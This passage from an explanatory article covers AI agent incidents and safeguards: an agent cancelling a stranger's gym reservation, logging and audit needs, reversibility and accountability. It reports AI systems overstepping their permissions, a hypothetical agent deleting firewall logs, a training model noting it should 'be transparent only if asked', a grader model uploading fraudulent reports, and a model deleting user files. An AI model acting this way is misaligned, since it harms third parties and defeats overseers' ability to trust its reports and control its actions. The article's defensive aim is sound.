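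| Sandbox with a list of permitted sites | No help, because the job required the gym's system | Would have blocked the portal unless it was on the list | Would probably have blocked the payment |
| Rules on each call | Could have refused to cancel other people's reservations | Hard to write, because the commands went through a public reporting page | Could have refused payments from any account the testers hadn't provided |
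| CaMeL's two models | No help without a further policy | No help without a further policy | No help without a further policy |

The gym could also have prevented the cancellation by checking who owned the reservation. The Australian Signals Directorate's notice advises businesses that run online services to add such checks, since agents may find and exploit weaknesses quickly.

### What a log needs to record

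When a limit fails, somebody has to find out what happened. Suppose an agent for a customer of Station Bikes cancels a hire. Its harness might record this:

```
time:      14:02:51
agent:     hire assistant, for customer 318
call:      cancel_hire {"booking": 1043}
reason:    "frees a folding bicycle for Friday"
rule:      none applied
approval:  not requested
result:    cancelled
```

The record shows who the agent was working for, what it did and why nobody stopped it. But it doesn't show whether booking 1043 belonged to customer 318, which is the most important fact. Only Station Bikes' server has that information, so an investigator would also need the company's records. The versions of the model and tools matter too, because the same agent may act differently after an update.

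The agent shouldn't be able to change its own log. In an invented example from the agencies' guidance, an agent installs security updates and can write to every file on a company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and also "clean up" the firewall's logs. The agent deletes this evidence because its permissions allow it to. The guidance recommends keeping logs where agents can't write to them, and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it.

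An agent's own account of its work can be useful but is weak evidence. Bird learned about the cancellation only because the agent told him. In one of OpenAI's published cases, however, a model in training left notes telling its later self to hide mistakes, including the instruction "Be transparent only if asked." An investigator should compare an agent's reports with the records from the harness and the applications.

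Somebody also has to read the logs. Agents produce long, repetitive logs, and records of the Medicare breach sat in OpenAI's for nearly eight weeks before the security team documented it. Automated monitoring can search logs much faster, and OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all its training and evaluation runs. But monitoring models can also fail. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check one another.

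### What can be undone

Mistakes are easiest to reverse when they change data that the user owns and has copied. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, records reports from several developers that the model deleted files and databases. A snapshot taken before the job would let a developer restore most of the data, as long as the agent can't delete the snapshot too. Changes made after the snapshot would still be lost.

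Changes that involve other people are harder to reverse. If a gym removes someone from a waiting list by mistake, adding them again may put them at the end. A refund returns the money for a cancelled hotel room, but someone else may have booked the room by then. An email can't be taken back once a stranger has read it.

A developer can design the agent so that its mistakes are easier to catch or undo. An email tool can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and a file tool can move files to a recycling folder and delete them a month later. The agent can also leave irreversible steps, such as payment, until last, so that a mistake it finds earlier wastes only time. These measures add delay, and a room or a seat may sell out while the agent waits.

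### Who answers for the harm

At least four parties contributed to the gym incident. Bird asked whether he could move up the list, Anthropic's model cancelled a stranger's reservation, OpenClaw's software let it act without asking, and the gym's system accepted a request it should have refused. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* (2026) notes that the case raises questions about legal accountability. The person who lost their place had no part in this and may have had an agreement only with the gym.

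Inside an organisation, the question is easier to settle in advance. Settling it early matters most when several agents share the work. For example, one may plan a payment, another look up the account and a third send the money. If the payment is wrong, each log may show that an agent did its own part correctly, but not which decision caused the mistake.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had built the model, set the task and run the agent, so there was little doubt about whose agent it was. But OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the incident to email the affected agency. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a European code that gives AI providers five days from becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and 15 days for other serious harm. A five-day limit would have expired by 17 August. It isn't clear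 that the Medicare breach would count as serious under that code, and the reports go to European authorities, not to the public. Even so, the deadlines show that some regulators expect much faster notice than Australia received.

### Low-risk tasks and personal agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's notice extends to individuals the six agencies' advice to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But OpenAI and Meta sell personal agents that work with their users' email and logins. A person's main mailbox contains medical letters, bank statements and password resets, so anyone who follows the advice strictly would have to keep agents out of it and give up one of their most useful features.

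Booking a pilates class is an ordinary errand, so judged by the task alone, Bird was following the official advice. The risk came from what his agent could do on the gym's system, which he probably couldn't have known in advance. An ordinary errand can therefore be risky even if, as the companies can reply, people mostly want help with such errands and the agents ask before sensitive actions.

The notice also recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when they may affect other users or third-party services. A personal agent could, for example, search and compare freely but need approval before it books, cancels, pays or writes to anyone. The agencies' longer guidance recommends starting with little autonomy and adding more as the agent proves reliable. A user could begin with drafts and a small spending limit, check the results for a month, and then decide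 which approvals to drop.
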